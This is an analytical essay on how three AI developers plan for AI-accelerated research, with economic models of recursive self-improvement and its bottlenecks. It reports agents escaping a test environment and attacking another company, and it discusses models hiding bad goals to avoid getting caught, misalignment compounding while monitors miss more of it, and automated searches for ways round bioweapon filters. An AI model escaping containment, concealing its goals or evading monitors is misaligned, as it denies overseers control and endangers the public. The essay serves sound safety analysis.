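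OpenAI has to train and test a model before its staff can work with it, and by the summer of 2026 training and testing had themselves become dangerous. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in its unreleased Astra model. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most serious level of cyber capability in its safety rules.

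The company's own evaluations revealed this before release, as they were meant to. But it learned of a possible critical capability within days, in a model it was already running. On the gradual view, a developer has the whole period between two public releases to learn from a system. With Astra, OpenAI had to start strengthening its controls before the first public release.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's June policy paper had already warned lawmakers that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments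 enough of how capabilities are changing. It also asked them not to discourage iterative deployment.

These changes move much of the learning to an earlier stage. A developer can train a smaller version of a planned model, examine it, and use the findings before committing to the full run. The developer can therefore still work step by step within a training programme, and the same method could work for automated research. But it can't provide the "real-world usage" from which OpenAI had hoped to learn about reasoning models in 2025, and the July failures show that tests can miss problems until people use a model for real work.

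### Who sets the pace

Kahn finds a circular argument in Pachocki's essay that OpenAI does not entirely resolve. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. On that reasoning, developers should respond to the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI, even though Pachocki also calls for them to slow down.

Pachocki distinguishes between what OpenAI should do alone and what developers should do together. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He also stresses that this does not make it right for the research community as a whole to greatly accelerate AI research. These positions are consistent, since a developer can try to keep up with its competitors while arguing that all of them should slow down.

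But his reason for pursuing RSI is a problem for the gradual view. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI should build the next system when it has learned enough from the current one. If it pursues RSI to keep up with competitors, the timing also depends on what those competitors do, and OpenAI may build the next system before it has learned enough.

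## How does Anthropic plan for progress that it expects to speed up?

Anthropic does not appear to have published a general assumption that AI progress will be gradual. Its main statements contain nothing like Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity or OpenAI's view of AGI as gradual. Since 2023, Anthropic has expected AI to speed up AI research, and that year it also warned of sudden changes in what models can do. But it still learns how to make the next model safe by studying the current one, so its plan needs some kind of continuity, which it argues for separately with each model.

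### Learning from models that may change suddenly

The approach goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company thought methods for finding and fixing safety problems would be very hard to plan in advance, so researchers would have to develop them through trial and error on real models. It called its research plans short-term bets that it was ready to change.

Anthropic argued that testing safety methods only on small, harmless models, though safer, wasn't enough because large models differ in kind from small ones, partly due to "sudden, unpredictable changes" as models grow. Some safety methods work only on large models, and some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Anthropic's case for building frontier models therefore rests partly on progress not being smooth in every respect. If researchers could reliably predict how large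 models would behave by studying small ones, they could do much more of their safety work on models well behind the frontier.

Anthropic also thought that AI performance improved predictably with more data, more computing power and better algorithms. Particular behaviours can still change suddenly while overall performance improves predictably. In the same post, the company expected that using AI in AI research would make the transition to very capable systems "especially swift". It said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that it had to prepare for the one it anticipated.

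Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would be, so it prepared for three cases. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the company's work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it, and Anthropic's job is to find safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would then have to produce convincing evidence of this and help stop people from building such systems.

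Learning from each generation of models works worst in the pessimistic case. Anthropic acknowledged that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. If so, a long run of well-behaved models would be weak evidence that the next one is safe. The company said it should act as though it may be in the pessimistic case until it has sufficient evidence that it is not, but did not say what evidence would be sufficient.

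Anthropic proposed that researchers get practice early by deliberately training traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, then measuring how the traits change as models get larger. This would give researchers examples to study even if ordinary models show no warning signs. But a trait deliberately trained into a small model may not behave like one that arises by itself in a large model.

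### One model at a time

Anthropic came closest to a general statement about how smoothly AI progresses in October 2024, in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). There it reviewed how well it had followed the first version of the policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. That version called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous, even if developers scaled it up sixfold in the meantime. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It saw little danger in this "at present", because capability improvements "happen more smoothly with scale", but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

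Google DeepMind also measures progress this way, by comparing capability with inputs. But Anthropic offered this as an observation about 2024, not as a planning assumption.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives a more detailed argument. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reasoned that many people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, some for high-stakes work, so someone would probably have seen signs if it had been consistently pursuing bad goals. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was similar enough in training and ability that a dramatic change in its goals was very unlikely, and that it would probably have caught a smaller change.

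The argument applies only if the developer has experience with a model trained in a similar way, that model is not dramatically weaker than the new one, and close scrutiny of it has turned up no significant warning signs. Anthropic stressed that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. Anthropic also relied on direct tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour and of its ability to hide bad goals, and said that none of these lines of evidence was enough on its own.

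The argument from experience would fail if a model decided that it could not risk getting caught and behaved well for many months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models at or below the frontier of early 2026 would reach that point without "intermediate failures" that gave researchers a warning. This is a continuity assumption about misbehaviour rather than capability. It assumes that models will be bad at hiding their goals before they are good at it.

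Faster research makes the first two conditions harder to meet together. A developer that releases small improvements every few weeks keeps each model similar to the last but has less time to watch the last one in use. If it waits longer, it gets more experience, but research continues and the next model may be much stronger. When Anthropic made the argument, it had only about three months' experience with Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025.

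Training may also have to change. Anthropic avoided training its models on extremely long tasks or tasks in the real world so that it wouldn't reward them for seeking power. A company that wants AI to run research projects lasting weeks may find these tasks hard to avoid, and each such change in training makes experience with earlier models less relevant.

### A stall, compounding gains or full RSI

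In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 forecast, Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures.

In the first, progress stalls. More computing power and data may not produce good research judgement, in which case developers would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the basic design that all current frontier models share. The supply of chips and electricity could also limit progress. Favaro and Clark don't think this future is likely, because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. This evidence is limited because, as they recognise, growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until it starts to slow.

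They don't say how a stall would affect alignment, but they expect it to give governments and societies the most time to adapt. Safety researchers would presumably gain time too. Existing models would still create problems, though. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find security flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. The defenders' main problem shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough.

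In the second future, AI does most of the work of AI development, while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this future. The pace of progress depends on the steps that have not sped up, such as people's review of code. On alignment, they expect people and AI systems to build the tools needed to check that AI output can be trusted.

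Those tools would have to do much of the checking. Favaro and Clark imagine 100-person companies doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. At the lower figure, each person would be responsible for the work of 100 people, or about 4,000 hours of work a week. Someone who spent 20 hours a week checking it would have 18 seconds for each hour of work. People could still judge the results, but mostly by reviewing summaries and checks that AI systems had prepared.

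The third future is full recursive self-improvement (RSI), which they call plausible. The pace of progress then depends entirely on how much computing power the AI systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently. People mostly oversee and check a growing "virtual lab" that the AI systems run.

Favaro and Clark don't assign probabilities to these futures. But if Clark still held his May forecast that full RSI was more likely than not by the end of 2028, he must have seen the second future mainly as a stage, possibly a short one, on the way to the third.

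### Alignment when models build models

Favaro and Clark count how alignment turns out under full RSI among the things they are least certain about. In the good case, models are aligned enough and have good enough research judgement to find solutions that people have missed. They might also be wise enough to stop development if they can't find solutions. In the bad case, the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control.

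Small differences between generations matter a lot if each model passes its faults on to the next. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000. Its tenth successor will misbehave in about one task in 17 if each generation does so 1.5 times as often as the one before, but in only about one in 9,300 if each does so 0.8 times as often.

But after one generation, the two paths are hard to tell apart. In 1,000 test tasks, researchers should expect 1.5 failures on the bad path and 0.8 on the good one, so they would learn almost nothing from a single failure. They could run many more tests, but misbehaviour may also become harder to spot. If it becomes 1.5 times as common while the share that monitors catch falls by a third, the number of known cases stays the same. Favaro and Clark similarly worry that developers may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which trend they are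 on.

Compounding also limits Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6. Each model in a series can be very similar to its predecessor while the tenth differs greatly from the first. People have a chance to notice this drift when they build the models and use each one for months, but under full RSI, the models would do most of the building and much of the checking.

### Reports and goals on a schedule

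Anthropic's rules used to consist mainly of promises to apply a set level of safeguards if a model reached a set level of capability. Anthropic (2026) explained in February why it was replacing that system. It had left the safeguards for models several generations away largely undefined, because it was hard to know what those models would need. The capability levels had also proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

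Biological weapons were the main example. By then Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, so Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

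The new policy, which also dropped an earlier pledge to pause, requires Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report assesses the company's models and safeguards together and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Unlike the system card for each new model, it covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. The Roadmap lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress in public and hopes this will push its departments to work together on them.

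In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objected that goals which are not commitments do little to constrain decisions about releasing models. He guessed that Anthropic keeps these goals out of the policy itself because they change so often. The research institute GovAI was more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, hoping that other companies would adopt both documents, though it thought the new policy's overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out.

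#### How old a report can get

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic may include information from after that date but does not guarantee that it is complete. A report can therefore be a month out of date when it is published and seven months out of date by the time the next one replaces it.

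If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it more than triples in those seven months. If the doubling time fell to two months, task length would grow about elevenfold in the same period.

The August 2026 report covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic published it on 14 August, after the longest delay allowed. Claude Opus 5 came out between the two dates. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while".

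Anthropic addresses this problem by publishing extra analyses between full reports. It must publish one when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the next full report, Anthropic must also review any decisions it made since the last one to use such models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable.

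These rules tie the reports to capability as well as the calendar, as a plan for accelerating progress needs to. But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about an internal model, not when staff start using it, so staff may use the model for more than 30 days before the public reads any analysis of it.

A report can also be wrong on the day it covers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed filters that block help with biological weapons as one of the company's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in those filters that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), had not noticed it earlier. More frequent reports would have helped only if someone had checked whether the filters were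 running.

The tests behind the reports are also becoming less useful for measuring progress. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In August, Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. By then, according to rud.is, models scored too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to show much further progress.

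#### Goals that keep moving

Anthropic has revised the Roadmap often since February. One success was a system that automatically searches for ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared it with outside hackers on eight questions and three generations of filters, and it matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. The system took one to two days, while the hackers' contests had taken weeks to months. Improvements like this could keep the oversight cycle short, at least for the part that involves attacking a known safeguard.

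Progress on alignment goals was less clear. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired its goal of upholding Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic had done much of the work but had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also separately checked a sample of its training data and found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company said it wanted more time to think about which alignment goals would be most effective. The Roadmap then had no dated alignment goal, four months after Favaro and Clark had named alignment under RSI as one of their greatest uncertainties.

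Other parts of the timetable are also tight. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of the Roadmap's goals by then, but its target date for a broad improvement in security is July 2027. Anthropic has also been slow to update the Roadmap. In November 2026, the section on current models was still dated 22 February and described the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low, although the August report had raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk to low.

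Anthropic has started to treat the pace of AI development as a problem in itself. In October it wrote in the Roadmap that "Speed itself could become an important risk factor", because automated research might advance faster than both safety measures and governance. It set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to either publish policy options for slowing development or explain why it had decided not to.

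### How the three developers compare

| Developer | What it treats as smooth | What it expects may break | What it relies on if that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Capability gained per unit of input, counting AI's research effort as an input | Gain per month, once AI matches experts at machine-learning research | Checks that come closer together, AI help with safety work, and a halt if safeguards are not ready |
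| OpenAI | Gain per oversight cycle, so that each system teaches enough for the next | The final step to full RSI, which it does not know how to take safely | Human decisions before each new system, limited internal use, and tests during training |
| Anthropic | No general assumption; it argues that each new model is close enough to the last | Gain per month, and possibly gain per oversight cycle | Regular and extra risk analyses, Roadmap goals, government policy on pace, and a pause if rivals verifiably join in |

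The table simplifies OpenAI's position the most, because OpenAI's chief scientist also expects capability to keep rising steadily with computing power. The halt in Google DeepMind's row comes from Albanie's account of the plan.

Anthropic's position is the hardest to refute because Anthropic never claims that progress in general will be smooth. But without that claim, the company has to make its case again whenever a new model differs enough from the previous one.

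## Could bottlenecks keep automated research gradual?

The developers' plans would be much easier to carry out if automated research sped up progress only a little. Sceptics expect this because of bottlenecks, the parts of the research process that don't speed up and so limit overall progress. A team with AI programmers still has to wait for training runs to finish, and it can't run more experiments than its chips allow.

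A bottleneck might prevent acceleration, delay it by some years, or let progress speed up only to a certain pace. If there is such a limit, a developer needs to know how high it is, because progress at three times today's pace is a very different problem from progress at a hundred times.

### When does the loop speed up?

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that when A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the computing power. Let I be research effort. Then

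(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

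While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to keep A growing at a steady rate. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in step with efficiency. That gives I = cA, where c depends on how many chips there are. Putting this into the equation gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

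If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as the software improves. If it is smaller, growth slows down. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Google DeepMind's "foom" is the case where r is above 1, and its "fizzle" is the case where r is below 1.

With β set to 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. This ratio is about 1.13 at r = 0.83 and 0.87 at r = 1.2. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

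| | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for the third doubling | 7.6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Months for the tenth doubling | 17 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Months until software is 8 times as efficient | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Months until software is about 1,000 times as efficient | 108 | 60 | 35 |

At r = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so progress must fall below what the equation predicts before then. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore also estimate how far today's software is from its effective limits.

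The eightfold gain is probably the first row of results that matters to a developer, and there the three cases differ by only four months. Someone watching the first year of automated research would have great difficulty telling whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down.

A fizzle can also begin with a large speedup. Suppose automation raises research effort tenfold overnight, with λ at 0.83 and β at 1. Software progress immediately becomes almost seven times as fast. It then slows so gradually that efficiency would have to grow about 76,000-fold before the pace returned to its level before automation. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration on fixed chips, but not a large increase in pace that lasts for years.

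### Estimates close to the threshold

The best data on r come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues compared its efficiency gains with the number of tests its developers ran each day, and estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is below 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The number of tests is also a strange measure of research effort here, because it reflects computing power for experiments more than the thinking that AI researchers would supply.

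Estimates of r depend as much on the method as on the data. A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, those rates were 55% and 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates were 1.08 for linear programming, 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 3.54 for programs that solve logic problems. Only the last had a 90% interval entirely above 1, and each estimate used a single figure for progress over the whole period. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, summarizes this work as a default value of 1.25. The same methods give only about 0.25 for productivity in the whole US economy, so research does seem to have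 unusually high returns in software.

Two newer papers give estimates for AI itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 1, because the efficiency of AI training and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

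So the estimates cluster around the value at which the prediction reverses. They also come almost entirely from research done by people, and we don't know whether the returns would be the same if AI systems did the work.

### The work that stays slow

The equation with I = cA assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, Amdahl's law applies. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument about computers in the 1960s, but it works for any job with a part that doesn't speed up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

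1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a model takes 50 weeks to develop, of which 40 go on coding and analysis and 10 on human decisions and review. If AI makes the 40 weeks of work ten times faster, they shrink to four, and the project takes 14 weeks. It is about 3.6 times faster, although AI sped up 80% of it tenfold. Even if the coding and analysis took no time at all, the project would still take 10 weeks, so it could never be more than five times faster.

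This bottleneck limits the pace of research, but the limit rises as AI learns more of the work. If AI learns to do half of the remaining human work, the share it can speed up rises to 90% and the limit rises from 5 times to 10. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. Sceptics are right that the last few tasks matter far more than their share of the working day suggests, but a developer can rely on the limit to keep progress gradual only for as long as AI can't learn those tasks.

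Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, builds a model around this moving cap. Most growth models treat researchers as interchangeable and add up their effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so he separates progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.

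He finds that the loop runs away only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company can run more and more AI programmers, but the tasks that people still have to do hold up progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's model also has a much higher ceiling than Amdahl's law, because researchers can concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. With the degree of substitution he assumes, research capacity at 80% automation could in principle reach about 62 times what people achieve alone, compared with five times under Amdahl's law, though only with a practically unlimited supply of AI labour. The cap therefore depends heavily on whether more work on other tasks can make up for the slow ones.

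He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The returns on efficiency are the 1.07 given earlier, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. The loop runs away in 49% of simulations that draw from the whole range of uncertainty. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing studies' estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. The loop runs away in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

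Tadepalli's 49% is based on a fixed number of chips and counts only those that run AI researchers. He deliberately leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which many sceptics consider the main bottleneck, so 49% should not be treated as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers usually have to test an idea about training to find out whether it works. If a company had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. They could use that time to choose experiments better or design smaller ones. Whether AI can keep speeding up AI research depends on how far this kind of thinking can replace computing power.

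Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ is above 1, a company with plenty of labour can do without much of the computing power. When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however much labour the company adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the outcome depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the loop still runs away if r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the loop can run away only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. In that case, a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. Strong dependence on experiments is therefore one of the few bottlenecks that could prevent a runaway loop on fixed chips rather than just slow it down.

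Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power can replace labour. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes.

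But the largest models also grew so much that an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

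So 27 company-years of data support two opposite conclusions, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, which gave research a third as much as training. They applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, that about 90% of the computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

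*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a middle case, where σ equals 1, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour accounts for one-third. If chips are fixed, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which puts them below 1, so the loop would fizzle even without a hard ceiling.

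#### Forethought's replies

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, takes the sceptics' argument seriously and tries to answer it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. Epoch AI had pointed out that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that if σ were similar for AI, software progress could never exceed about six times today's pace, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. Estimates of σ from across the economy imply caps of between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

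He doubts that these figures carry over to AI. They come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, not what happens when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The sample is small and the question is hard, but the result suggests that ability matters separately from the number of researchers.

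Companies can also invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of, which may be why economists tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks rather than decades. They would also need only one good route to better AI. If large experiments were holding them up, they could work on the software around a model, or on learning more from small experiments.

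Davidson's most interesting reply is that research is limited by how many experiments a company can run, and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that these get bigger as models do. But Davidson points out that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

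This is good evidence against the view that only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence about a company with a fixed stock of chips, because companies' total computing power grew enormously in that decade, and smaller experiments may have made up for the large ones they couldn't run.

Davidson concludes that a limited supply of chips probably won't slow the early stages of an explosion. In his preferred range for σ, from about 0.83 to 1, the bottleneck makes little difference while AI does up to a thousand times as much research work as people, but a large difference at 100,000 times. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better software as though it were extra chips, could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He finds the compute objection unconvincing, but still thinks growth on that scale is less likely than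 not.

Even the sceptics' figures allow a substantial speedup. Suppose better methods account for half of AI progress and can come at most six times as fast, while the other half comes from computing power that grows as before. Overall progress would then be up to 3.5 times as fast, compared with the factor of about two that METR measured at Anthropic.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Nobody needs to settle the value of σ to ask whether the loop is sustaining itself now. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, trace it one link at a time. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the gain from each trip round the loop is bigger than the gain that started it. In their notation, it does so when

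(return to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They estimate two of the three links. They put the return to research at about 1, so doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To close the loop, those 4.5 points would have to make the next round of research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

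Evidence on the remaining link is thin. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If that figure is right and we spread it over the 16 points, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Even that rate is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

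This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up. AI can speed up a company's progress by making its researchers more productive, without each improvement leading to a larger one. The company would then need more chips or people to speed up again.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to writing most of Anthropic's code. If the first eight points made staff only 1.2 times as productive, and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 16% a point, which is around the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return to keep rising, and say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

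The loop may be weaker if Ramez Naam is right that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. A model could then gain many benchmark points without becoming much more useful to researchers. His criticism is also relevant to Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns, which is derived from METR's task lengths. But capability would become an obstacle in Tadepalli's model only if that estimate were more than three times too high.

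#### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would make progress come in what they call growth spurts. If training depends on two procedures that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, progress is rapid at first. But Amdahl's law applies to software as it does to working hours. Once the improved procedure uses almost no computing power, the other accounts for nearly all the computing power training still needs, and overall efficiency has only doubled.

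Some kinds of improvement also have a built-in limit. If the low-level code that runs a model uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, further research can at most double the code's speed. AI is likely to be best at this kind of work because it can check immediately whether the code runs faster. Improvements to a model's basic design are harder to check but may offer much larger gains.

A spurt can end and then start again when a new model can do the work that was the bottleneck. This is arguably less convenient for a developer than a steady speed-up, because the developer might see acceleration stop and conclude that it has time, even though the next model is about to remove the bottleneck.

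The gains may also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at improving algorithms, coding and mathematics but progressing more slowly elsewhere. The loop could then accelerate inside a company without much effect on economic growth. Narrow gains might still be dangerous, because AI could also become much better at finding flaws in software, a task whose results are relatively easy to check.

### Which bottlenecks could AI remove?

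The models above mostly hold the number of chips fixed, which makes it easier to see whether software improvements alone could cause runaway progress. In practice, companies keep buying more chips, and they also depend on things the simplest models omit, such as data.

| Bottleneck | What it does to acceleration | Could AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that only people can do | Caps the pace, at a level that rises as AI learns more of them | Yes, if models keep learning new tasks |
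| Chips for experiments | Prevents a runaway loop if thinking can't replace experiments; otherwise slows or caps it | Partly, through smaller and better-chosen experiments |
| Chips for training | Delays the benefit of methods that work only in large models | Only by helping companies get more chips |
| Data | Delays it, especially for skills that are hard to check | Partly, by making practice tasks |
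| Experience of the real world | Delays broad abilities more than skill at AI research | Not much, because the experience itself takes time |
| Limits to how efficient software can be | Caps the total gain | No |

A shortage of chips for training could slow progress even if experiments required no chips. Some algorithms seem to help mainly in large models. In research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pre-training methods became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. At that limit, models would stop improving until the company had more chips, even if automated researchers kept finding better methods.

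AI can help to get those chips. Better models earn more money, which pays for more computing power, which makes the next models better still. The stock of AI chips has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also treats software as only one of three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. Loops that involve hardware are slower, though, because they require new factories and data centres, which other people can block. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A bottleneck in chips may therefore hold progress to roughly the pace of construction, which is fast by the standards of most industries but much slower than an intelligence explosion.

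Data may be easier to get. Companies can probably gain only once from filtering poor text out of their training data. But they also need practice environments for the later stages of training, and automation can help make these, as it did for the developer's employee who made a thousand of them with AI tools. Automation works less well when it is hard to tell whether the model has done the task properly.

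The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI system can't get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow and expensive interaction with the real world. On this view, more computing power would not remove the bottleneck. An AI meant to run a hospital would have to learn from hospitals, where it takes weeks to find out whether a treatment has worked. Millions of copies could learn in parallel, but they would still have to wait weeks for each result.

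The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a related reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organisations need time to adopt it even when the methods improve quickly.

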